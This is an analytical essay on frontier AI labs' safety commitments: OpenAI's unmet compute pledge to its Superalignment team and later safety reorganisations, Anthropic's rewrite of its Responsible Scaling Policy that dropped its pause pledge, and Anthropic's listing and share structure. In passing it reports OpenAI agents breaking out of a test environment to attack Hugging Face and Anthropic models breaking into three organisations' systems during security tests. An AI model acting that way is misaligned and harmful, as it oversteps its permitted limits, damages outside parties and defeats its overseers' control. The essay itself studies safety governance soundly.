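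OpenAI also did not say when it would deliver the computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a person familiar with the team's work who said the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

It was also unclear who would receive the computing power. Sutskever and Leike pledged it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected "many teams to contribute", though they called the new team OpenAI's main bet. They said the team's work was in addition to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer, which suggests that those efforts were not meant to count towards the 20%. They did not name anyone to measure how much computing power was used.

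A hypothetical example shows how much these details matter. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and doubled it every year. The table shows how many units OpenAI would set aside for alignment under four readings of the promise, with the share of that year's total in brackets.

| Year | Total capacity | A fifth of 2023 capacity, every year | A fifth of 2023 capacity, spread evenly over four years | The same amount, mostly in the last year | A fifth of all capacity |
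|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 5 (2.5%) | 1 (0.5%) | 40 (20%) |
| 3 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 1 (0.3%) | 80 (20%) |
| 4 | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 5 (0.6%) | 17 (2.1%) | 160 (20%) |
| Total | 1,500 | 80 (5.3%) | 20 (1.3%) | 20 (1.3%) | 300 (20%) |

If capacity grows by a factor of *g* each year, a fixed amount that starts at 20% of the total is only 20%/*g*^(*n*−1) of it in year *n*. Promising a fixed amount is still reasonable, since a company cannot easily commit chips it has not yet bought. But the most generous reading in the table gives alignment research 15 times as much as the least generous ones. If OpenAI could leave most of the delivery to the last year, nobody could prove before the summer of 2027 that it had broken its promise.

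### The refused requests

The team lasted less than a year. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got much less, through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, between budget meetings, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

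In December 2023 the team published research describing experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources were anonymous and probably sympathetic to the team, but they agreed on the main point, and Leike complained of a shortage under his own name. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* later reported that an investigation by The New Yorker had found that the team received 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power. That would be far too little if the promise meant 20% or even 5% in the first year, but enough if OpenAI had meant to deliver most of it in 2027.

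The announcement's signers, Sutskever and Leike, stood to receive the computing power, while McGrew and Murati took part in deciding who got it. In Putnam's terms, each quarterly budget needed a new ratification, and the team had no vote and no agreed figure to cite. This looks more like voluntary than involuntary defection, because OpenAI's leaders could have told their staff to hand over the chips, whereas Google's leaders in 2018 faced employees who refused to do the work.

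The team's main asset was Sutskever's standing in the company, which he lost in November 2023. He never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement and no longer directed the team. Kahn's sources thought he was the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips, and five of them said the shortage worsened after he was gone. Another source said the team had the problem from the start. Both accounts may be partly right, but if the shortage began in the summer of 2023, Sutskever could not get the promise kept even as a co-founder with a board seat.

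### Leike's resignation and the end of the team

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. OODA Loop quotes Leike as writing that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, "until we finally reached a breaking point". He added that his team had spent months "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. His best-known complaint was that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He combined exit with voice by also appealing to the colleagues who stayed. Goldman (2024) reports that he told them he believed they could bring about the cultural change OpenAI needed, and that he was counting on them.

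OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and wrote that the company must "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They favoured testing the models then in development over theoretical work on how to make later, more powerful ones safe. Many engineers would share that view, but Altman and Brockman did not say whether the team had received the computing power it was promised.

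Former employees had a strong reason to keep quiet about a broken promise. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back their vested equity if they criticised the company, and employees had heard that they would also lose their shares if they refused to sign. Some of Kahn's sources would speak only anonymously because they feared for their equity. Altman said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, that OpenAI had never used it, and that he would have it changed. Other safety researchers left over the following months, and in August Fortune (2024) listed eight more, including John Schulman, another of OpenAI's founders.

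That summer US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. Altman then wrote on X that it was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This sounds more generous than the 2023 pledge because it omits the words "secured to date". But it may be much easier to satisfy, since work that OpenAI must do before it can sell a model, such as training ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests, could count as a safety effort. The 2023 announcement partly supports Altman's company-wide version, since it mentioned many teams, but it treated the safety of current products as separate work. The people who had joined OpenAI for the Superalignment team could also no longer claim any computing power as a team.

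### Further reorganisations

OpenAI reorganised its safety work several more times. In October 2024 Miles Brundage resigned, and the company disbanded his AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence. Early in 2026 it closed the Mission Alignment team, whose job was to explain the company's mission and keep staff committed to it. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and then left in the summer. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times, treats these closures as a gradual dismantling of OpenAI's work on long-term risk. They were less serious than the closure of Superalignment, though, because that team was running large experiments to solve alignment and these two were not.

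The July 2026 changes affected the people who test models and build safeguards. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whom he made vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

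In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether a model could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to prevent it. The change was part of "streamlining" before a planned stock market listing, according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026).

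An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that the Financial Times had described much the same arrangement, with senior staff in existing teams each responsible for a subject. The two sides therefore roughly agree on who does the work but disagree about whether those people are still one team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February to lead Preparedness, stayed at OpenAI to work on systems that can improve themselves.

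### Whether integration weakens safety staff

Chen defended the merger as a way to give safety staff more influence. In a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. A separate team may first see a model when it is nearly finished and the launch date is set, whereas staff who help train it can notice a problem months earlier, when it is easier to fix.

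The Superalignment team's experience gives Chen's argument some support. The team had its own name, famous leaders and a public promise of computing power, but it still could not get chips from the people who allocated them. OpenAI has since begun to describe its safety work by stage of a model's life instead of by team. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, covers research, internal use and public release in turn.

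The argument against integration is that it can keep conflicts between safety and speed from reaching top leadership. An independent head of safety who loses a dispute with the head of research can take it to the chief executive or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, so she may settle the same dispute herself before anyone above her hears of it. In Cyert and March's terms, this moves the conflict inside one unit, where it is easier to manage but harder for anyone else to see. Constantin also observes that, with the work divided by subject, no single team now has the whole picture, and a model with moderate skill at both hacking and acting on its own might be more dangerous than a specialist in either area would conclude.

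Rank also matters. Around the time of the merger, CNBC reported that Brockman, a co-founder and by then Altman's second-in-command, was taking charge of the ChatGPT business. Safety systems had an interim head who reported to a vice-president. A product team backed by Brockman starts with an advantage, even if Jain is very persuasive.

There is little evidence yet about which effect is larger. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but this happened in the same month as the merger, so it is almost no evidence of the merger's effects. Better evidence would be whether safety leads have delayed a launch that Glaese or Chen wanted, and whether they can go to the board's committee without permission. If both are true, integration has probably helped them. If they only attend more meetings, they have gained information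 but lost a separate voice.

### David Robinson's criticism

David Robinson, who had worked inside this system, concluded that its structure was not the main problem. He resigned from OpenAI around the start of October 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company, where he helped draft its safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

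He criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. He said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează*. He also called for new science to ensure more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching.

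Robinson considered fighting for change from within but thought it nearly impossible because the company moved so fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. OpenAI lost someone who knew its safety reports well and cared enough to criticise them, which is another example of Hirschman's problem. The company had also recently dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information, though Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure.

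OpenAI replied that it did not let its models outgrow its ability to manage and secure them, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that OpenAI also promised more work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring. The pauses are evidence that the company sometimes slows down, but they are weaker evidence against Robinson's main claim, because he would expect a company that learns by trial and error to stop after an accident. People Matters quotes him as writing that the debate must go deeper than "specific rules or new laws". This is a weakness in his proposal, because outsiders can check whether a company followed a rule much more easily than they can check its culture.

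### What a checkable budget promise would contain

OpenAI could have written the Superalignment promise as a rule. For example, it could have promised that the team could use 2,000 chips of a named type at any time from October 2023 to July 2027. The finance department would send the board a quarterly record of the team's use. If executives refused a request within that limit, they would have to give the directors written reasons, and if the company dissolved the team, its allocation would pass to a named successor. Leike would then not have needed Sutskever's influence to show in January 2024 that he was, for example, 1,500 chips short, though he would still have needed directors willing to act on it.

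Research needs are unpredictable, so a team of about 25 people may sometimes have no use for such a large allocation. Idle chips are expensive, and product teams would resent them. The rule could therefore let other teams borrow unused chips if they return them within a week or two of a request. This would keep most of the efficiency of a flexible budget, but executives would have to justify a refusal instead of the safety team having to justify each request.

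It also helps if someone other than the company's executives holds the resource. In February 2026 OpenAI promised $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. An outside organisation administers the grant, and OpenAI said it would not influence which projects received money, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Once OpenAI has paid, its executives cannot move the money to a product team at a quarterly meeting. But the sum is tiny compared with the cost of training a large model, and the recipients cannot use it to study OpenAI's unreleased models unless the company gives them access.

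Deadlines matter for the same reason. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) contrasts the Foundation's March 2026 promise of $1 billion in grants over the next year with its earlier promise of $25 billion, which had no time frame. Anyone can check in the spring of 2027 whether the Foundation granted the $1 billion, but it could delay the $25 billion indefinitely without breaking its promise.

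Another kind of safety spending is hard to cut because the company's own work depends on it. According to Constantin (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. If OpenAI requires monitoring whenever a model runs, the spending grows with the company, and no safety team has to ask for it every quarter. But the resemblance to the 2023 figure is a coincidence. Monitoring may catch a model that misbehaves today, while the Superalignment team wanted computing power for experiments of its own choosing on systems that did not yet exist.

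Someone who isn't competing for the chips would still have to inspect the records. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI began admitting outside assessors in November 2026 to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These assessors could probably also check how much computing power safety researchers receive, if OpenAI gave them the allocation records and let them publish the result.

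## Anthropic's promise to pause and its removal in 2026

A developer that promises to stop training if a model becomes too dangerous gives up little until that happens, unlike OpenAI when it promised computing power. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It removed the promise in February 2026, before it ever had to stop training while its rivals carried on.

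### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 1 covered models that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered Claude 2 and the other leading models at the time, which showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as large-scale harm directly caused by a model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

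Each level had its own safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to secure the model's weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them and even a state could do so only at significant expense. It could release the model only if world-class experts tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4 but promised to do so before training its first level 3 model.

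The tests had to catch a dangerous model before its training went too far. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which real danger would begin. If danger began at 600 units, for example, the tests would trigger at 100. A model that just missed the trigger at 99 units would be tested again at 396, still well below 600.

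If a test triggered and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it could resume after writing new tests and updating the policy. Otherwise it had to wait until it had defined the next level and put the security measures in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In its announcement, it assured customers that the policy would not disrupt existing products, so the promise had little effect on its sales teams in 2023.

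This version gave Anthropic almost no room to loosen its rules because of rivals' behaviour. According to a footnote, catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make the same risk acceptable in Anthropic's own. Anthropic could imagine loosening the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and then only in consultation with governments.

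### Who could change the policy

Anthropic's board could amend the policy without anyone else's consent. The 2023 version required the board to approve every change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors, but it did not specify who could propose a change. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes and the board approved them "in consultation with" the Trust, and version 3.0 has the same rule. The trustees can therefore argue against an amendment or try to influence it through the directors they elect, but they cannot veto it.

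The public gets very little notice of changes. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish a new text before it took effect, while version 3.0 lets it publish on the same day, so outsiders may first read a change when it is already in force. Neither version sets a minimum number of days' notice.

The pledge had the same weakness as the bet in Schelling's house example. Anthropic's executives, who would have had to carry out a pause, could propose cancelling the pledge, and only the directors had to agree.

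### Changes before the rewrite

Version 2.0, of October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards but relaxed the rules for testing. Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, dropped the fixed safety buffer because the science was too immature to support one, and replaced set tests with a general argument that a model was far from dangerous. It also reported four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version, listed in its log of updates (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some specified tasks without updating the policy, omitted some basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, and not designed one set of tests around the buffer. Anthropic judged the resulting risk minimal, which is plausible, but in three of the four cases its remedy included changing or clarifying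 the rule.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May it removed "sophisticated insiders" (roughly, employees with regular access to a model's weights) from the list of thieves that level 3 security had to stop. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users tricking a model into helping them, not from the few employees able to steal it. This argument may well be right, but Anthropic eased the requirement in the same month that it first applied level 3 safeguards.

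By then the policy also contained a wider exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

### The old and new wording

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The duty to delay covers only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

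| Clause | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a pause | Anthropic can build models faster than it can meet the safety rules for their level | A model needs level 3 security that is not ready, and another in training is at least as capable | Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and one of two conditions about competitors is met |
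| What stops | Training, release or both | Training of the new model; if interim measures fail, Anthropic also withdraws the first model or deletes its weights | Development and release, "as needed" |
| Condition about competitors | None, except in an extreme emergency | None, but Anthropic may lower the safeguards if a rival proceeds without them | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that catastrophic risk is contained |
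| When the pause ends | The safeguards are in place | Level 3 security is in place and sufficient | Anthropic can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead; in the second case, it matches its competitors' precautions |
| If the evidence is unclear | Stop training and investigate | Act as though the model has passed the threshold | Use best judgement about whether the conditions apply |

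The new conditions require Anthropic to delay if it is clearly ahead or if all its close competitors are careful. If even one close competitor is careless, Anthropic has no duty to delay, however dangerous its own model may be. Its staff and investors would also press hardest to continue in that situation.

The last row of the table may matter as much as the lead over competitors. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was safe enough, and doubt counted in favour of stronger safeguards. Now the duty to delay begins only when there is clear or strong evidence about rivals' unreleased models. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack this information, so doubt tends to favour continuing rather than delaying.

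In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, states that the company "would strongly consider" pausing. Employees can quote this in an argument, but it does not oblige anyone to pause.

### Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models and its riskier internal ones. It describes the threats they pose, the test results, the safeguards, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that rivals would create much of the danger anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. The Trust can therefore veto such a report, though it cannot veto changes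 to the policy itself, and the board could remove this power by amending the policy.

Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. They receive a nearly complete copy and may publish criticism. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with anyone there. Since April the Trust has been able to demand a review in other cases. It must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, none of whom can stop a launch.

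The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them "public goals" and says they are not hard commitments, but it promises to try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. Anthropic says the roadmap is meant to force progress on work that needs several departments, sometimes requires sacrifices from them, and can conflict with commercial priorities. By April it had met two goals, by launching some ambitious research projects on security and completing an internal report on data retention. Both were within its own control and required fairly few resources, so they are weak evidence of what it will do when a goal would delay a product.

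### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's official explanation is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

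Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a fuller account on the day it came out. He had helped METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and so has a financial interest in the company's success. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core aim. He had wanted the policies to make companies prepare safeguards urgently, to try out rules that governments might adopt, and to build agreement about the risks.

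Karnofsky's best evidence that this worked concerns jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Making Claude resist them on questions about chemical and biological weapons took work from the staff who ran its production systems, dealt with annoyed customers and managed the partners that offer Claude on their own platforms. Many of these people were busy and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something much like the policy. The policy gave the Responsible Scaling Officer an agreed aim to cite in departments with other priorities, much as a coalition agreement helps a minister deal with colleagues from another party.

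Anthropic's leaders thought that within two years its models might well cross thresholds that would require the next set of safeguards, including protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He also thought that the old policy had begun to distort the company's risk assessments. Assessors who know that a finding would stop the company have a strong reason not to reach it. Two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first of its thresholds for automated AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

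Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else to act. Anthropic had applied level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after considerable effort that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects this uncertainty to last a long time, and thinks a company that paused during it would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

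He denies that new dangers or fading hopes of regulation prompted the change, and says the main aim was to correct flaws in the design. But the most serious flaw he describes is that Anthropic might soon have had to keep the promise. The probability of the triggering event (*p*) had risen, and the loss from keeping the promise (*C*) looked enormous.

### Whether the promise ever bound anyone

Karnofsky argues that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy and always warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. The second claim fits version 2.2 much better than version 1.0, which allowed an exception only in an emergency. He accepts that many people thought the company had bound itself so that it could not back out later, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

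Readers who replied to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong were less forgiving. One recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding in this way. Most of them had said that outsiders should hold the company to it. This critic thought a pause really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders considered it a good idea, because they would rewrite the policy if they did not. Another reader had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned more, but not to drop the commitment to stop in response to danger, and wrote that people had made career decisions based on that commitment.

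A defender answered that the old text had stated clearly when Anthropic would pause, and that the chance of later amendment was a separate matter. The distinction is sound, but by making it the defender concedes most of the critics' case, since a clear rule protects little if the people it restrains can replace it. Karnofsky replied that anyone should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. Some of the stronger claims did come from his colleagues. Hubinger (2023), who worked at Anthropic at the time, had presented such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* as the concrete proposal that campaigners for a pause lacked.

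Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. His companion post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, as saying that he had never believed in the policy at all and had been right to call it empty. A reader then asked where Yudkowsky had said so in advance.

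The word "empty" goes too far if Karnofsky is right about jailbreaks. He has an interest in saying that the policy achieved something, but he also admits he is unsure whether the jailbreak work deserved so much effort, which makes his account more believable. The policy seems to have changed what Anthropic did while compliance was only moderately demanding and its leaders wanted to be seen complying. It gave nobody the power to insist on compliance once that would probably have meant pausing for several years. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research organisation that studies AI policy, concluded that honesty about such constraints is better than retaining commitments a company will not follow. That is a fair defence of the 2026 text, but it does not help people who joined or trusted Anthropic because of the 2023 text.

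### What is known about the debate inside Anthropic

Karnofsky pushed for the change for about a year, so Anthropic's leaders had plenty of time to hear objections. He also says staff were confused about what level 3 security was supposed to achieve. Some thought it should stop even technically skilled colleagues with authorised access from stealing a model, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Little else is public, and the policy's change log does not record how the directors voted, what the trustees advised, or whether any group of employees opposed the rewrite.

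Employees can report a breach. Under version 2.2, they could write anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. Version 3.0 gives them a choice of recipients, including an executive who does not report to the officer, and requires quarterly updates to the board. In February 2026, Anthropic also revised its internal rules on reporting and retaliation and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. It promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns, which puts them in a better position than OpenAI's former employees were in 2024.

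It is unclear how often anyone uses these channels. In 2025 Anthropic said it would periodically release information about reports of possible breaches, but in version 3.0 it says only that it "may" give public notice of a serious one. An employee can use the channels to report that Anthropic has broken a rule, but once the board has removed the rule, the same conduct is no longer a breach.

Employees' ability to hold leaders to safety commitments also depends on what they are allowed to read. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised unredacted Risk Reports to all employees with regular clearance. In July it changed this to at least 200 employees, who could still put a lot of pressure on leaders. The rest would get lightly redacted copies, because some of the information was too sensitive to share widely in a growing company.

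### The limits on military use

The week it dropped the pause, Anthropic kept another restriction despite heavy pressure from the Pentagon. The company's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. On 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Dario Amodei until that Friday to agree.

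Amodei publicly refused on the Thursday. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts defence contractors' use of a supplier. Anthropic sued in March, and its executives told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington let a related designation stand for the time being.

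The same leaders took the two decisions within days of each other, so they are useful to compare. One difference is how easily people could see a breach. If Anthropic had signed new terms without the two exceptions, anyone who read them would have known that it had given way. The duty to pause, by contrast, depended on the company's own judgement of a risk that its experts could neither establish nor rule out. Clarity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Google removed its 2018 ban on weapons work, which was also fairly clear.

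Refusing the Pentagon also hurt fewer of Anthropic's factions than a long pause would have. It reduced government sales and threatened business with defence contractors, but Anthropic's researchers could keep training models and its other customers could keep buying them. The refusal had some benefits too, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States that weekend. A long pause would have hurt almost every faction, including safety researchers who want to study the newest models and own shares in the company. A loss of billions is large, but several years without a better model might lose the company much more.

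Support from staff is harder to compare. Employees at rival companies, including Jeff Dean, openly backed Anthropic against the Pentagon. Giving in would have angered many of the people Anthropic hopes to recruit. The people who cared most about safety disagreed about the pause, and one of them led the effort to remove it. Putnam's model would predict trouble for a leader who dropped a commitment against united opposition at home, but the opposition to removing the pause was divided, and much of it was outside the company.

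The simplest explanation is that Amodei and his colleagues still wanted the military limits and no longer wanted the pause. If so, the refusal is good evidence that they will make a large sacrifice for something they believe in, but it doesn't show that the limits bind them, because nobody has seen what would happen if they changed their minds.

### The pauses of August 2026

Anthropic did stop some of its work later that year. At the end of July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities. It had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings where models learn by trial and error) for several weeks.

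The policy does not appear to have required either step, because its duty to delay applies only to highly capable models and Anthropic had not announced that it had one. The old pledge probably would not have required them either. Version 2.2 listed hacking as an ability to investigate but set no threshold for it, so hacking skill alone, however great, would not have triggered a pause.

This gives Karnofsky's argument some support, since Anthropic's leaders used their discretion to respond to a danger that the earlier rules had not covered. But they acted after their models had broken into other organisations, and they stopped part of their work for weeks. The 2023 promise was to stop before harm occurred and to stay stopped until the safeguards were ready.

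## Who can overrule whom at Anthropic after its 2026 stock market listing

Anthropic's board removed the pause pledge in February 2026 without anyone else's consent. When the company listed its shares nine months later, it changed the rules on who elects directors and who can block their decisions. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that the company applied confidentially to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June, published its registration statement on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that another amendment, on 10 November, offered shares at $70 to $78. The top price would value Anthropic at about $1.02 trillion. Trading began on 19 November.

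### Five kinds of share

An ordinary share gives its owner a vote and a claim on the company's value. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a share structure that separates the two, so people can hold most of the votes without owning most of the company.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the total | Yes |
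| F | The seven co-founders, through one jointly held share | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one share | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |
| N | Mostly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |

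General matters are those that go to all shareholders, such as electing the directors whom the trust does not choose. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the founders' 50.1% and the trust's majority of board seats apply to different decisions, so they should not be added together. Together, the founders and the trust can choose every director.

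Class N shares let Anthropic raise money from its suppliers without giving them votes. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of these shares alongside the public offering, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share only when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

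### How the founders cast their vote

The founders hold the Class F share through Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Each member has one vote, so any four can normally direct the whole 50.1%, and Dario Amodei cannot do so alone. Some decisions need more than a simple majority, according to the description of the final prospectus in Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

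If the founders cannot reach a majority, their share of the vote generally follows the split among Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, the founders' share also splits 60–40, and the proposal receives 60% overall. Public shareholders can therefore decide a general matter only when the founders fail to agree.

The founders can vote even then, because they also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's personal holding at 1.6% of the total vote after the offering. The seven holdings add up to about 11% of the total vote, or more than a fifth of all Class A votes. If the founders voted those shares the same way as their joint holding, they would have about 61% of the total vote.

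*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that new share issues do not dilute the 50.1% and that founders can keep their say after giving away 98% of their shares. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80%. A founder who does so will lose less money from a costly safety decision, which should make such a decision easier to take, but will also lose less from a foolish decision.

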